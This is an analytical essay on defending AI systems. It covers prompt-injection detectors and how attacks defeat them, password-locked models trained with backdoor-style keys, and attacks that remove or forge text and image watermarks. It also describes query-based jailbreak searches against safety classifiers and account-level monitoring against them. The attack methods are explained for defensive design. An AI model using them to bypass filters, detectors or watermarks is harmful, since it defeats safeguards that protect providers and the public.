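Known-answer detection is designed to catch this with a secret random string. Before the assistant sees the email, the service sends it to a separate detection model, preceded by an instruction to repeat the string and ignore the text that follows. If the model repeats the string, the service treats the email as clean. If it doesn't, something in the email has presumably overridden the instruction. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023), an early comparison, found this the most effective of the existing detectors, although some injections got past it. A later version, DataSentinel, uses a detection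 model trained to follow injected instructions more readily, so that an injection is more likely to stop it from repeating the string.

In *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) identified a structural flaw in the check, which puts the secret word in the same prompt as the attacker's text. Without knowing the word, an attacker can write an injection that makes the detection model return it but has a different effect when the assistant later reads the same email. A longer word would not help, because the attacker never has to guess it.

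The extra training makes this worse. Suppose the detection model follows the injected instruction 95 per cent of the time, follows the service's instruction 3 per cent of the time, and otherwise produces something unrelated. An ordinary injection would escape detection 3 per cent of the time, but one that asks for the secret word would escape 98 per cent of the time, because following either instruction produces that word.

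In tests on DataSentinel, the detection model returned the secret word 94 per cent of the time on average. Choudhary and colleagues report detection rates as low as 1.5 per cent, with the injected task then succeeding up to 88 per cent of the time. When the injected task was summarisation, which DataSentinel had used in training, the detector still caught about half of the attempts. The attacker in these tests controlled all the untrusted text, which makes the attack easier than hiding a sentence in a genuine email. That advantage does less to explain the comparison with the untrained detector, which showed that the extra training improved detection of older attacks by only about 1 per cent and reduced detection of the new one by up to 88 per cent.

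Under the detector's rule, the word could appear only if the model had followed the service's instruction. A model reading the attacker's text cannot enforce this rule, although ordinary code could.

### Tags that the model has to write

*FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an attempt to authenticate instructions with HMAC, has a similar difficulty. It generates five fresh tags for each request. Two mark the user's instruction and the outside text in the prompt. In the output, the other three mark the model's reasoning, its response to the user, and its responses to anything else. The model answers every instruction it finds and puts each answer in the matching section, and ordinary code then keeps only the section for the user.

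HMAC prevents outsiders from predicting the tags, but the model can still put the wrong answer between them, because an attacker can inject an instruction to place the attacker's answer in the user's section. When Wang and colleagues tested such an attack, it never succeeded on GPT-3.5 but worked 26 to 34 per cent of the time on Llama 3 8B, depending on the injected task. They used 100 examples per task, so zero successes on a task is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 per cent.

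In tests on GPT-3.5, the attack succeeded in 6 to 18 per cent of cases without the secret tags, and in 34 to 56 per cent without the written policy telling the model how to sort its answers. So most of the protection came from the model's ability to follow instructions and relatively little from the cryptography. The method still beat the other prompt-based defences in the same tests, which makes it a reasonable extra layer. But the HMAC gives it none of the assurance that HMAC gives a signed message.

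### Models that a passphrase unlocks

In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) put the secret in the model's weights. They trained Llama models to answer medical questions when the system prompt contained a key of ten random tokens, and to refuse them otherwise. They describe the key as a backdoor trigger, an input that training has tied to a particular change in behaviour. In the medical experiment, the models answered or refused as intended on at least 99.7 per cent of the test questions.

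To test whether an attacker could guess the key, the researchers tried wrong keys of 5, 10 and 20 random tokens, ten of each length, and the models refused every time. This is very weak evidence that the key is hard to guess. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^45 ten-token keys, so thirty random guesses would fail against almost any lock. Nearly correct keys would have been a more useful test, because a model learns an association and doesn't necessarily require an exact match. In *Identity Lock* (2025), models unlocked on a chosen word, and when that was an ordinary word such as "vivid", synonyms unlocked them almost completely. Locks that used invented words mostly held.

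The SudoLM key is also hard to change. Liu and colleagues list the single fixed key as a limitation and warn that it could leak. The company would then have to retrain the model to replace the key, so the scheme fails Kerckhoffs's third requirement.

A later paper, *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested a variant of SudoLM that used permission labels in the system prompt instead of a secret key. Users with no special permission got answers to restricted questions in 4 to 18 per cent of cases, depending on the model, while users with a valid permission for a different subject got them in 79 to 100 per cent. The models had apparently learned to recognise that a user had some permission, but not to check which one. These results don't test the original key, and the researchers were promoting their own method, which has the model write out an authorization decision before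 it answers. That method did much better, but the smallest model trained with it still answered 6.5 per cent of restricted questions from users with no permission at all.

He, Duddu and Asokan (2025), in *Locket*, reviewed four other schemes that lock a model with a password. They judged that adversarial prompts could get around three of them and that all four were vulnerable to customers sharing or guessing passwords. Their alternative has no password. The provider identifies the customer in the usual way, and a separate program looks up which features that customer has paid for. For each feature the customer may not use, the program attaches an adapter, a small set of additional weights that makes the model refuse requests for that feature.

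This takes the secret out of the model but still relies on training to make the model refuse. He and his colleagues report that their attacks succeeded up to 5 per cent of the time. A company selling access to a mathematics feature could probably accept that rate, but it is high if the locked feature is dangerous knowledge.

### A refund assistant

The safer design is for ordinary code to store the secret, check submissions against it, and pass only the result to the model. Sam and colleagues recommend something similar, and add that developers should perhaps give models no access to confidential data.

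Suppose an online shop has an assistant that can refund up to 50 dollars. For a larger refund, the customer needs a six-digit approval code from a manager. The quickest way to build this is to put the code in the system prompt and tell the model to ask for it. But a six-digit code contains about 20 bits, so an attacker could recover it in about 200 trials at Green's rate. A customer might also persuade the model to give the refund without the code.

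The shop could instead build it as follows.

1. The customer logs in on the website, and the server takes the account from the login. Nothing the customer types in the chat can change it.
2. The model discusses the problem with the customer, then calls a refund function with the order number and the amount.
3. The server checks that the order belongs to the account, that the amount is no more than the customer paid, and that nobody has already refunded it.
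4. If the amount is over 50 dollars, the website opens a form for the approval code. The server compares the entry with the code it has stored for that order and amount, and allows five attempts. Someone guessing at random has a 1 in 200,000 chance.
5. If every check passes, the server sends the money, cancels the code and tells the model "approved". Otherwise it tells the model "not approved".

The form matters because anything the customer types in the chat becomes part of the model's input and probably of a stored transcript. Making the payment depend on the server's own result is equally important. If a customer convinces the model that a manager has approved the refund, the model may embarrass the shop by saying so in the chat, but no money moves. The length of the model's reasoning also cannot reveal the approval code, because the code was never in the model's input.

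The same approach works for restricting access to most functions. The server can leave a tool off the model's list when the caller lacks permission, and refuse the request if the model calls it anyway.

### Data the model needs for its task

The model needs a password only for the comparison, so the password can stay out of the prompt. The refund assistant does need the customer's order history, and perhaps the delivery address, to have a sensible conversation. *TRAP* (2026), a benchmark for models that hold private data while doing a task, found that most models leaked more of it when the user simply claimed to be authorized. Openly hostile wording made most models leak less, so a test that uses only obvious attacks may make a model look safer than it is.

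Server code can still limit the damage by restricting which data the model receives. If the model gets only the logged-in customer's records, a customer who talks it into revealing everything learns only what the account page already shows. The server can also give the model a conclusion instead of the underlying data. For example, it can use a customer's fraud score to decide whether a refund can go ahead, then give the model only the decision.

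This is harder when the model has to reason with the confidential fact. An assistant that negotiates prices needs the lowest price the shop will accept, because every offer depends on it. The shop could have code calculate each offer and use the model only to word it, but it would lose much of the flexibility it wanted from a model. An email assistant has a different problem because it must read private messages alongside text from strangers, which may contain an injection. Choudhary and colleagues mention defences that restrict where the model's data can go, on the assumption that the model will be fooled. These defences may also limit what the assistant can do.

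A company has the fewest ways to protect confidential information once it is in a model's weights. A server can withhold a database record from an unauthorized caller, but every caller to a model is served by the same weights. A company that trains a model on confidential records has to rely on learned refusals or run a separate model for people allowed to see those records.

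## Deciding how much a watermark detector should reveal

A watermark detector is ordinary code, so a caller can't persuade it to reveal its secret key, as they might with a language model. But the detector adds up weak evidence from hundreds of words, so a text can fall just short of the threshold for detection, unlike a password, which is either right or wrong. An attacker who can find out how close a text is to the threshold can improve it one word at a time.

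### How a keyed text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time and usually has several reasonable options for the next one. The most widely studied scheme, which Carmona and colleagues describe, uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each token, then slightly raises the probability of the green tokens. If "cold" is green and "chilly" is red, the model becomes more likely to choose "cold". In most versions the division also depends on the preceding tokens, so "cold" may be red in the next sentence. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens.

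If a text has *T* tokens, *g* of them are green, and the green list holds a fraction γ of the vocabulary, the detector computes

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

The *z*-score is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds what chance predicts. If half the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.5), a 200-token human text would have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. A watermarked text with 130 green tokens has a *z* of 4.2, which human writing reaches about once in 90,000 texts. A provider willing to accept one false alarm per 1,000 human texts would set the threshold at 3.09, or 122 green tokens. A school that checked 10,000 human-written essays at that threshold would still get about ten false alarms.

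A watermark can fail in two ways. In *removal*, somebody rewords the generated text to pass it off as human. Each replacement token has an even chance of being green, so rewording half the text above leaves about 15 of the 30 extra green tokens. The count falls to 115, *z* falls to 2.1, and the detector no longer flags the text. In *forgery*, somebody adds the mark to a text the model never wrote, for instance to blame a provider for a defamatory article. A human text with 100 green tokens needs 22 more, so a forger who knew the colours could swap 22 red words for green synonyms, which is 11 per cent of the text. Random swaps would gain nothing on average. (Each swap also changes the lists for the next few tokens, which helps removal and complicates forgery.)

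Some schemes leave the model's word probabilities unchanged and use the key only to choose each word. One of them, Gumbel-max, uses the key and the preceding tokens to give every candidate a number *r* between 0 and 1, then picks the candidate with the largest *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is its probability. Suppose "cold" has a probability of 0.6 and an *r* of 0.5, while "chilly" has 0.4 and 0.8. The results are 0.31 and 0.57, so the model writes "chilly". Averaged over all keys, it still chooses "cold" 60 per cent of the time. The detector recomputes *r* for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − *r*), which is 1.6 for "chilly" and averages 1 per token in human writing.

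### Why no standard public detector exists

In both schemes, the detector uses the same key as the generator, so a provider that published the key to let everyone check texts would also let them forge the watermark. Digital signatures avoid this problem for ordinary messages, because the public key can verify a signature but can't produce one. However, a signature becomes invalid if a single character changes, and a watermark has to survive editing.

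*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to hide a signature inside generated text. In one design, verification works only if an unbroken stretch of the text survives. Other work shows that a robust version is possible in principle but intractable in practice. Answers can also be too short to hold a signature. A common type is 512 bits long, so it would need 512 tokens at one bit per token, but the answers in the paper's tests averaged 360 tokens. Milis and colleagues conclude that no cryptographic design is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once. A provider therefore has to decide how much a statistical detector should reveal to outsiders.

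### Early attacks through the detector

In the late 1990s, researchers showed that even a yes/no detector could reveal how to remove a watermark. In a *sensitivity attack*, the attacker degrades a marked image until the detector only just accepts it, then changes one pixel slightly and queries the detector again. If the answer becomes "no", that change weakened the mark. Repeating the test for each pixel reveals which way to change each one to weaken the mark. If the detector computes a weighted sum of the pixels, the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels. An image of a million pixels would take about a million queries, or 17 minutes at a thousand per second.

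In 2000, the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a music-industry project, invited the public to defeat its proposed audio watermarks and put a detector online to judge the attempts. According to Deng, Nakra and Wu (2026), in *Position*, the online detector imitated one inside a music player. Attackers had no description of the procedures, but by collecting inputs and the detector's replies they could often evade it. (The industry later threatened legal action against researchers who planned to publish their results.)

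The finished product would have been easier to attack than the challenge, because every player would have contained a detector that its owner could query without limit. A watermark detector that a company ships inside a phone or browser today has the same weakness.

### Newer image detectors and Broken Arrows

Image watermarks have since moved from hand-designed signal processing to neural networks, which seems to have made them easier to attack through the detector. In *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, Gesny and Giboulot (2026) compared two recent schemes, Videoseal and TrustMark, with the 2008 scheme Broken Arrows, which hides its mark along secret directions derived from a key. They marked 200 images at equal strength and set each detector to a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

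One attack used only the detector's yes/no answers and up to 2,000 queries per image. To erase the mark every time, it had to change the pixels of Broken Arrows images more than five times as much as those of images from the newer schemes (a difference of nearly 15 decibels). When the attacker could inspect the neural detectors, it could erase their marks with changes almost too small for ordinary pixel values to record. Erasing Broken Arrows marks took about ten times as much change, even though the attacker had the secret key.

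Gesny and Giboulot explain that neural networks have blind spots, where a tiny change flips the verdict, and that the newer detectors have no key separate from the network. Deng and colleagues call such a detector security by obscurity. If its weights leak, the company has to train another.

Both researchers have published with one of the designers of Broken Arrows, and the comparison favors that older scheme in some ways. It tested only whether a mark was present, though the newer schemes can also carry messages of 100 bits or more, and it left out cropping and rotation. Videoseal was slightly more robust to attacks that didn't use a detector, and some forms of neural regeneration damaged Broken Arrows more. The comparison also didn't include SynthID, Google's watermark.

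### What each level of access is worth to an attacker

Providers usually keep text detectors private because they assume access would make attacks easy. Milis and colleagues at Meta and the University of Maryland compared four levels of access to measure how much easier attacks become.

- With no access, the attacker edits blindly.
- With yes/no access, the attacker learns whether the detector flags a text.
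- With p-value access, the attacker also learns how likely an unwatermarked text would be to score at least as high.
- With per-token access, the attacker sees how much each token contributes to the score.

The removal attacks started with 1,000 watermarked answers to everyday questions, generated by a 7-billion-parameter model. The forgery attacks started with 1,000 answers written by humans. A smaller language model did the rephrasing, and another model suggested replacement words. The detector allowed one false alarm per 1,000 texts. The table gives the success rates against Gumbel-max with a single key.

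| Attack | No access | Yes/no | Per-token scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Removal by editing up to 10% of words | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Forgery by editing up to 10% of words | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |

If a detector reveals per-token scores, an attacker can try to remove the watermark by replacing the words that most strongly indicate it, or by steering a paraphraser away from them. A forger can use the same scores to steer a paraphraser towards such words, which succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time against a green-list watermark with one key.

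The yes/no attacker used the detector only to decide when to stop. To remove a watermark, the attacker generated increasingly free paraphrases and kept the first one the detector didn't flag. This raised the success rate by 11 percentage points and, across the schemes tested, changed the texts slightly less than blind rephrasing did.

Hiding the detector does little to prevent removal by rephrasing, which works 70 per cent of the time without access to it. Forgery, however, almost never succeeded without detailed scores, so a provider deciding what to reveal should worry mainly about forgery.

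A patient forger could probably do better than the yes/no column shows. At one false alarm per 1,000 texts, a forger who submits a thousand quite different versions of an article can expect about one to pass by luck. Milis and colleagues also had their yes/no attackers choose every word blindly, but the sensitivity attack shows that verdicts on texts near the threshold can guide those choices.

A forger could take a genuine watermarked text, weaken it until it only just passes, and append a short phrase from the text they want to forge. If the detector returns "yes" when the phrase ends in "cold" and "no" when it ends in "chilly", then "cold" has the higher score in that context. Testing 50 candidates for each of 22 words would take about 1,100 queries, plus more to keep the text close to the threshold and account for each word's effect on the next few tokens. Milis and colleagues did not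 test this attack, so their 0.3 per cent figure applies to a forger who makes much less use of the detector's answers.

### Why a p-value reveals almost as much as token scores

An attacker can work out token scores from p-values for the whole text by comparing the results before and after an edit. In the 200-token example, 121 green tokens give a p-value of about 0.0015, and 122 give about 0.0009. If changing one word lowers the p-value from 0.0015 to 0.0009, the change added one green token.

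For Gumbel-max, the attacker knows the public formula that turns a total score into a p-value and can run it backwards. They submit the text with and without a token, recover both totals, and subtract:

$$\text{score}(v) = S_{\text{with } v} - S_{\text{without } v}.$$

The calculation has to use total scores, because a p-value also depends on text length, which differs between the two versions. Removing a word from the middle changes the context of the next few tokens, which adds some noise. A paraphraser that adds one token at a time avoids this noise, because everything before the new token stays the same.

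Milis and colleagues estimate that an attacker who sees only p-values needs at least twice as many queries as one who sees per-token scores. They argue that the attacks are otherwise equivalent, but they don't report separate success rates. Rounding the p-value would hide small changes, but every rounding step creates another boundary that the attacker can probe, whereas a yes/no answer has only one.

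### The split-key detector

Milis and colleagues propose using two keys and publishing only one. The model uses one of the two keys at random for each token, so each key marks about half the tokens. The public detector tests the public key. The provider's private detector averages the scores under both keys, so it has more evidence.

An attacker guided by the public detector mostly changes the public score. The two scores should be about equal on untouched text, watermarked or not, so a large gap suggests tampering. The provider measures the gap as follows.

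1. For each token, it subtracts the private score from the public score, then adds up the differences to get a total *T*.
2. It flips the sign of each difference at random and adds them up again. On untouched text this makes no systematic difference, because either key was equally likely to have marked any token.
3. It repeats the random flips 50,000 times. If fewer than about one in 1,000 of the new totals is as extreme as *T*, it flags the text.

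If the private detector finds a watermark, it checks for a high public score, which suggests forgery. Otherwise, it checks for a low public score, which suggests removal. The random flips are a fair comparison only if the model uses both keys equally often.

The next table shows how often attacks fooled the public detector, how often they fooled the combined score, and how often they fooled the combined score and also passed the tampering test. All percentages are of the texts attacked. The attacker could see every token's public score in every row except the last.

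| Attack | Fooled public detector | Fooled combined score | Also passed tampering test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery, editing up to 10% of words | 56.3% | 22.8% | 18.4% |
| Forgery, editing up to 20% of words | 99.3% | 84.9% | 18.8% |
| Forgery, up to 20%, stopping at a planned margin | 99.9% | 69.8% | 44.7% |
| Removal, editing up to 10% of words | 99.8% | 79.3% | 32.4% |
| Removal, editing up to 20% of words | 99.9% | 99.2% | 2.9% |
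| Rephrasing without a detector | 92.3% | 82.0% | 81.7% |

A careless attacker can't easily succeed, because small changes leave enough of the private signal for the combined score to be right, and large ones create an obvious gap. But a forger who knows about the tampering test can make changes between these extremes. The forger in the third row stopped once the public p-value was 100 times smaller than the threshold, and nearly 45 per cent of the forgeries passed both private tests. Milis and colleagues describe forgery under their design as mostly detectable, which is only just true of this attack. Several of them also developed TextSeal, the watermark they used to test the design, so an independent attempt to break the design would be useful.

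The split works better if the public detector gives only yes/no answers. Attackers who edited up to 40 per cent of the words, stopping as soon as the public detector returned "no", evaded that detector 99.1 per cent of the time but evaded the combined score only 10.4 per cent of the time. Attackers who ignored the detector and edited the full 40 per cent evaded the combined score 77 per cent of the time. The first group did worse because the public verdict led them to stop too early, so the split's advantage shrinks if attackers keep editing after the verdict changes.

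### What the split costs

The public detector has only half the evidence, so it misses more watermarks. On full-length answers, it missed 9 per cent, while the private detector missed 1.7 per cent. On the first 100 tokens, the public detector missed about three-quarters and the private one missed 42 per cent, so a public detector of this kind would be a poor way to check short emails.

The extra test also adds false alarms. Either the watermark test or the removal test can flag an ordinary human text by mistake, so about two in 1,000 such texts would be flagged, or 2,000 in a million. A stricter threshold for each test would bring the total back down, but the detector would miss some attacks.

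A more awkward problem is that only the provider, or a partner it trusts, can run the tampering test. A journalist who ran the public detector on a forged article would see "watermarked" and could not tell that the private detector gives a different result. The person harmed by the forgery would have to ask the provider, which may itself be accused of generating the article. Splitting the key makes sense only if the provider also offers a way to settle disputes quickly.

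### Learning a watermark from its outputs

An attacker can collect watermarked text even if the detector is private. They can then estimate which words the key makes more likely by comparing how often each word follows a given context in watermarked and in ordinary writing.

Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024), in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, tried to forge Google's text watermark, which they ran on their own model at ETH Zurich. The share of forgeries that both read well and fooled the detector was 4 per cent after 30,000 queries and 15 per cent after 90,000. The same method had succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against earlier green-list schemes. They hadn't adapted it to SynthID-Text, so a more specialised attack might do better. Their forgeries also left statistical traces that a separate test could detect, given enough text.

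Much of the improvement came from making the watermark depend on more of the preceding tokens. Long contexts rarely repeat, so an attacker sees too few examples of each to learn the pattern. But changing any token in a context destroys the mark on the token that follows it, so longer contexts also make the watermark easier to remove. An ordinary paraphraser removed SynthID-Text's watermark more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with 2 and 26 per cent for two older schemes.

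Carmona and colleagues found the same trade-off in a wider comparison. They measured how often forgeries passed and how much of the signal, the detector's ability to tell marked text from ordinary text, an edit could remove. Against a scheme with one fixed green list, forgeries always passed, but the most damaging edit removed only 15 per cent of the signal. Against SynthID, forgeries passed 6 per cent of the time on one of the two models tested, which is barely better than chance because the detectors allowed 5 per cent false alarms. The worst edit removed 66 per cent of SynthID's signal. Their own scheme fell in between, with 33 per cent of forgeries passing and 53 per cent of the signal lost.

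The tampering test in the split-key design offers little protection here, because genuine outputs contain both marks and an attacker learns them together. Milis and colleagues report that when the watermark depended on two preceding tokens, this attacker could forge most texts without creating a gap. With three tokens, the attack succeeded at most 3 per cent of the time. A provider should therefore choose how many preceding tokens the watermark depends on before deciding what its detector will reveal.

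### The dispute over SynthID for images

In April 2026, a software developer who goes by Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID for images and to show how to strip the watermark from generated images and insert it into other works (Weatherbed, 2026, *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, The Verge). The article's verdict was "Kind of, but not really," and Google said the claim was untrue.

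Google spokesperson Myriam Khan told The Verge it was "incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks", a statement repeated in AIChief's *googles ai watermark system cracked*. Her statement doesn't rule out the tool working on some images, and it doesn't mention inserting watermarks. Despite its headline, AIChief had not independently verified the project and judged that novices couldn't casually use it to add or remove the mark. The claim that the system was cracked is unproven without independent tests on a large set of images.

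Inserting a forged watermark would probably do more harm than removing a real one, because it could make a genuine photograph look fake. In July 2026, SynthID helped expose a fabricated image of the US senator Mitch McConnell, and the mark had survived screenshots and sharing across several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. OpenAI had started using SynthID for its images in May. As more people rely on such results, a forged mark becomes more useful to someone who wants to discredit a real picture.

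Removing a watermark may also leave evidence. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Ateniese and colleagues (2026) tested six tools for removing image watermarks and trained a separate forensic detector for each. These detectors recognised more than 98 per cent of the processed images and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of clean ones. A new tool might escape detection until someone trains a detector for it, and a 1 per cent false alarm rate is too high for a platform that checks millions of photographs.

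### Choosing a private, yes/no or split-key detector

A private detector suits cases where only the provider needs the answer, for example to keep its own model's output out of future training data. It is also safest against forgery, provided an attacker can't learn the watermark from the model's outputs. But anyone else who wants to check a text depends on the provider's cooperation. The EU's AI Act asks for marking methods that work across companies as far as is technically feasible, so a fully private detector may also be hard to defend to regulators.

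For most providers that want public checks, a yes/no service is probably the best compromise. It should return no score, p-value or highlighted words, and it needs query limits because of the threshold attack described above. Milis and colleagues suggest answering at random when a score is very close to the threshold, though they didn't test this. The service would have to give the same text the same answer every time, or an attacker could repeat the query and average out the randomness. Honest callers with borderline texts would sometimes get the wrong answer.

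A split-key detector is most useful when other companies need to run the check on their own computers, such as inside an email program. Anyone with the software can extract the token scores, so the provider should assume that the public half of the key is fully exposed. A provider that offers only a yes/no web service can also split the key to keep a stronger private test for disputes, but its public detector will miss more genuine watermarks.

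A provider should also plan for replacing the key, which is harder for a watermark than for a login. It can mark new text with a new key, but text already in circulation carries the old one. If the detector stops testing for the old key, it can't recognise that text, and if it continues, anyone who has the old key can still forge the watermark. Each additional key adds false alarms. If the detector tested ten keys separately, each with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, nearly 1 per cent of human texts would match at least one, unless the provider made each test stricter. The detector could report which key matched, so that a match with a leaked key would count only if other evidence showed that the text was older than the leak.

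## Limiting and watching repeated queries to safety filters

A provider can replace a leaked watermark key, but a safety classifier, or filter, has no key to replace. The filter scores each text for harmfulness and blocks those above a threshold, and nobody knows everywhere that the boundary it learned in training is wrong.

A safety filter will be wrong somewhere because there are so many possible inputs. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 texts of 100 tokens. If a filter misclassified only one in 10^100 of them, it would still make 10^400 mistakes. A caller trying to get past the filter can use any harmful text that it wrongly accepts, whereas someone forging a message authentication code (MAC) needs one particular tag. The filter's replies also help the caller search, because similar texts tend to get similar scores. If the filter blocks about half of the caller's requests, each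 yes/no reply can give the caller up to one bit of information.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic has published more about its filters than most companies. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters built from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, called a constitution. It might permit explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbid explaining how to purify restricted ones. A language model writes sample requests and answers of both kinds, and the company trains classifiers on these samples, on translations of them, and on versions in the style of known jailbreaks. In the original design, one classifier read the request, and another read the answer as the model wrote it and could stop the answer partway.

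The second classifier did not receive the request, so it could miss a harmful answer written in code words that the caller had chosen. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that evaluates the request and the answer together. An initial test screens all traffic and passes about 5.5 per cent of it to a separate classifier. This test adds very little computation because it reuses numbers the model has already computed.

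### What thousands of hours of testing showed

For the first large test, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne and offered up to 15,000 dollars for a *universal jailbreak*, one strategy that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. Participants attacked a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so they report "over 3,000".

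No participant got answers to all ten questions at even half the detail an unguarded model would give, but participants did extract some harmful information. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later, more usable version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary traffic. The evidence for that version came from automated tests, in which it blocked over 95 per cent of generated jailbreaks, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone.

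Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web summary of the work, reports 183 active participants in the first test. It also describes a separate public demonstration in February 2025, in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. The filter held for five days. Over the next two days, four participants got all eight answers, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic notes that its automatic grader gave participants quicker feedback than a real attacker would get, and that it left the filter unchanged all week.

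These two results are compatible. If one participant in 339 can break a system, there is a 58 per cent chance that everyone in a group of 183 will fail. The versions and questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but the failure of 183 people is weak evidence that the best attacker in a larger group would also fail.

In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts against the January 2026 version, participants found no universal jailbreak and one "high-risk vulnerability", meaning an attack that got more than five of eight questions answered. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design, and calculate that the new version's rate is almost four times lower. The new version is probably better, but the counts alone don't establish that, because its rate is based on one discovery. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts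 would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time.

According to a footnote in the same paper, bounty participants also found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version, but experts working outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The hours in these tests measure what a particular group of people managed under particular rules, and an attacker with good software could do better.

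### The automated search of February 2026

In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that an automated search had got past two deployed filters, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the filter on requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. The only feedback the search received was whether each request had been flagged. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the search took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's filter, and 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's.

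Each query costs a twentieth of a cent or less, so price hardly limits such a search. The need for expertise does limit it for now, since the attack took months to develop and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. AISI tested the filters as they stood in November 2025, before Anthropic began its December trial of the version described in January, so the result doesn't show whether that version would have failed too.

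The test accounts were exempt from banning. On ordinary accounts, repeated flags would probably have led to a ban before the search finished. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* concludes that better filters alone may not be enough and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests. It adds that both companies have developed countermeasures to this attack.

### Counting flags by account, payer and similarity

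An operator can't predict which harmful input the filter will accept, but a search for one produces many rejections, which the operator can count.

The simplest method is to count queries per account. This works badly for a business whose single account carries requests from thousands of people, because one abuser could get everybody cut off. The operator can ask such a business to attach a stable identifier for the end user to each request, and then count queries per identifier.

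Counting queries per payment identity, such as a card or a billing company, catches callers who open many accounts but pay for them together. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes shared payment methods and coordinated timing among accounts that the company attributes to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek.

Counting similar requests together can link accounts that share no payment details. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and groups it with similar requests from all accounts. When a group has accumulated enough mildly suspicious requests, a language model reads them together. The system added almost no delay to about 99 per cent of traffic.

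The monitor was built to catch attackers who split a hacking task among several accounts. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks when six people spent two months trying to defeat it, because these testers kept reusing variants of the same attempt under new user names. Someone searching for a gap in a filter would probably leave a similar trail. The testers could sometimes delay detection by renaming files or changing vocabulary, which scattered related requests across several groups. The final design therefore compares each request with several nearby groups.

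False alarms are a bigger problem at this level. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, Brown and colleagues' monitor caught 65.8 per cent of attack campaigns and refused 1.47 per cent of harmless conversations. The best monitor that looked at one conversation at a time caught 55 per cent at the same false-alarm rate. In a stream with 272 harmful conversations, Brown and colleagues' monitor would refuse about 400 harmless ones, and attacks are presumably much rarer in real traffic. It seems better for a group alarm to start a review than to suspend anyone automatically.

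### Choosing a limit

Suppose a search needs 600,000 queries, the filter flags half of them, and the service suspends an account after 100 flags in a month. Each account then lasts about 200 queries, so the attacker needs 3,000 accounts. At 2 dollars each, they cost 6,000 dollars, about 18 times what AISI spent on queries to Anthropic's filter.

A lower limit makes the attack more expensive but suspends more honest users. Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05 per cent on a month of real traffic. Treating all those flags as mistakes, a customer who sends *n* requests a month gets 0.0005*n* false flags on average, and the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives the chance of reaching the limit. The table applies this to three invented customers:

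- a developer who sends 10,000 requests a month
- a toxicologist who sends only 1,000, but whose subject makes the filter flag 5 per cent of them
- a company that sends a million at the ordinary rate

| Flags allowed per month | Accounts the attacker needs | Developer suspended | Toxicologist suspended | Company suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60,000 | 56% | almost always | almost always |
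| 10 | 30,000 | 3% | almost always | almost always |
| 50 | 6,000 | almost never | 52% | almost always |
| 100 | 3,000 | almost never | almost never | almost always |
| 500 | 600 | almost never | almost never | 51% |
| 1,000 | 300 | almost never | almost never | almost never |

A limit of 100 would suit the two individuals but not the company, which needs an allowance that grows with its traffic. False flags also come in clusters, so one average rate for all customers would have hidden the toxicologist's problem.

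The share of requests flagged separates attackers from honest users better than the number flagged does. The service could also suspend any account with at least 20 flags if those flags make up more than a quarter of its requests. The attacker in the example would then need 15,000 accounts, and the toxicologist would not be suspended. The attacker could bring the share down to a quarter by adding 600,000 harmless queries, but these would cost only about 300 dollars at AISI's cost per query, so the service still needs the fixed limit.

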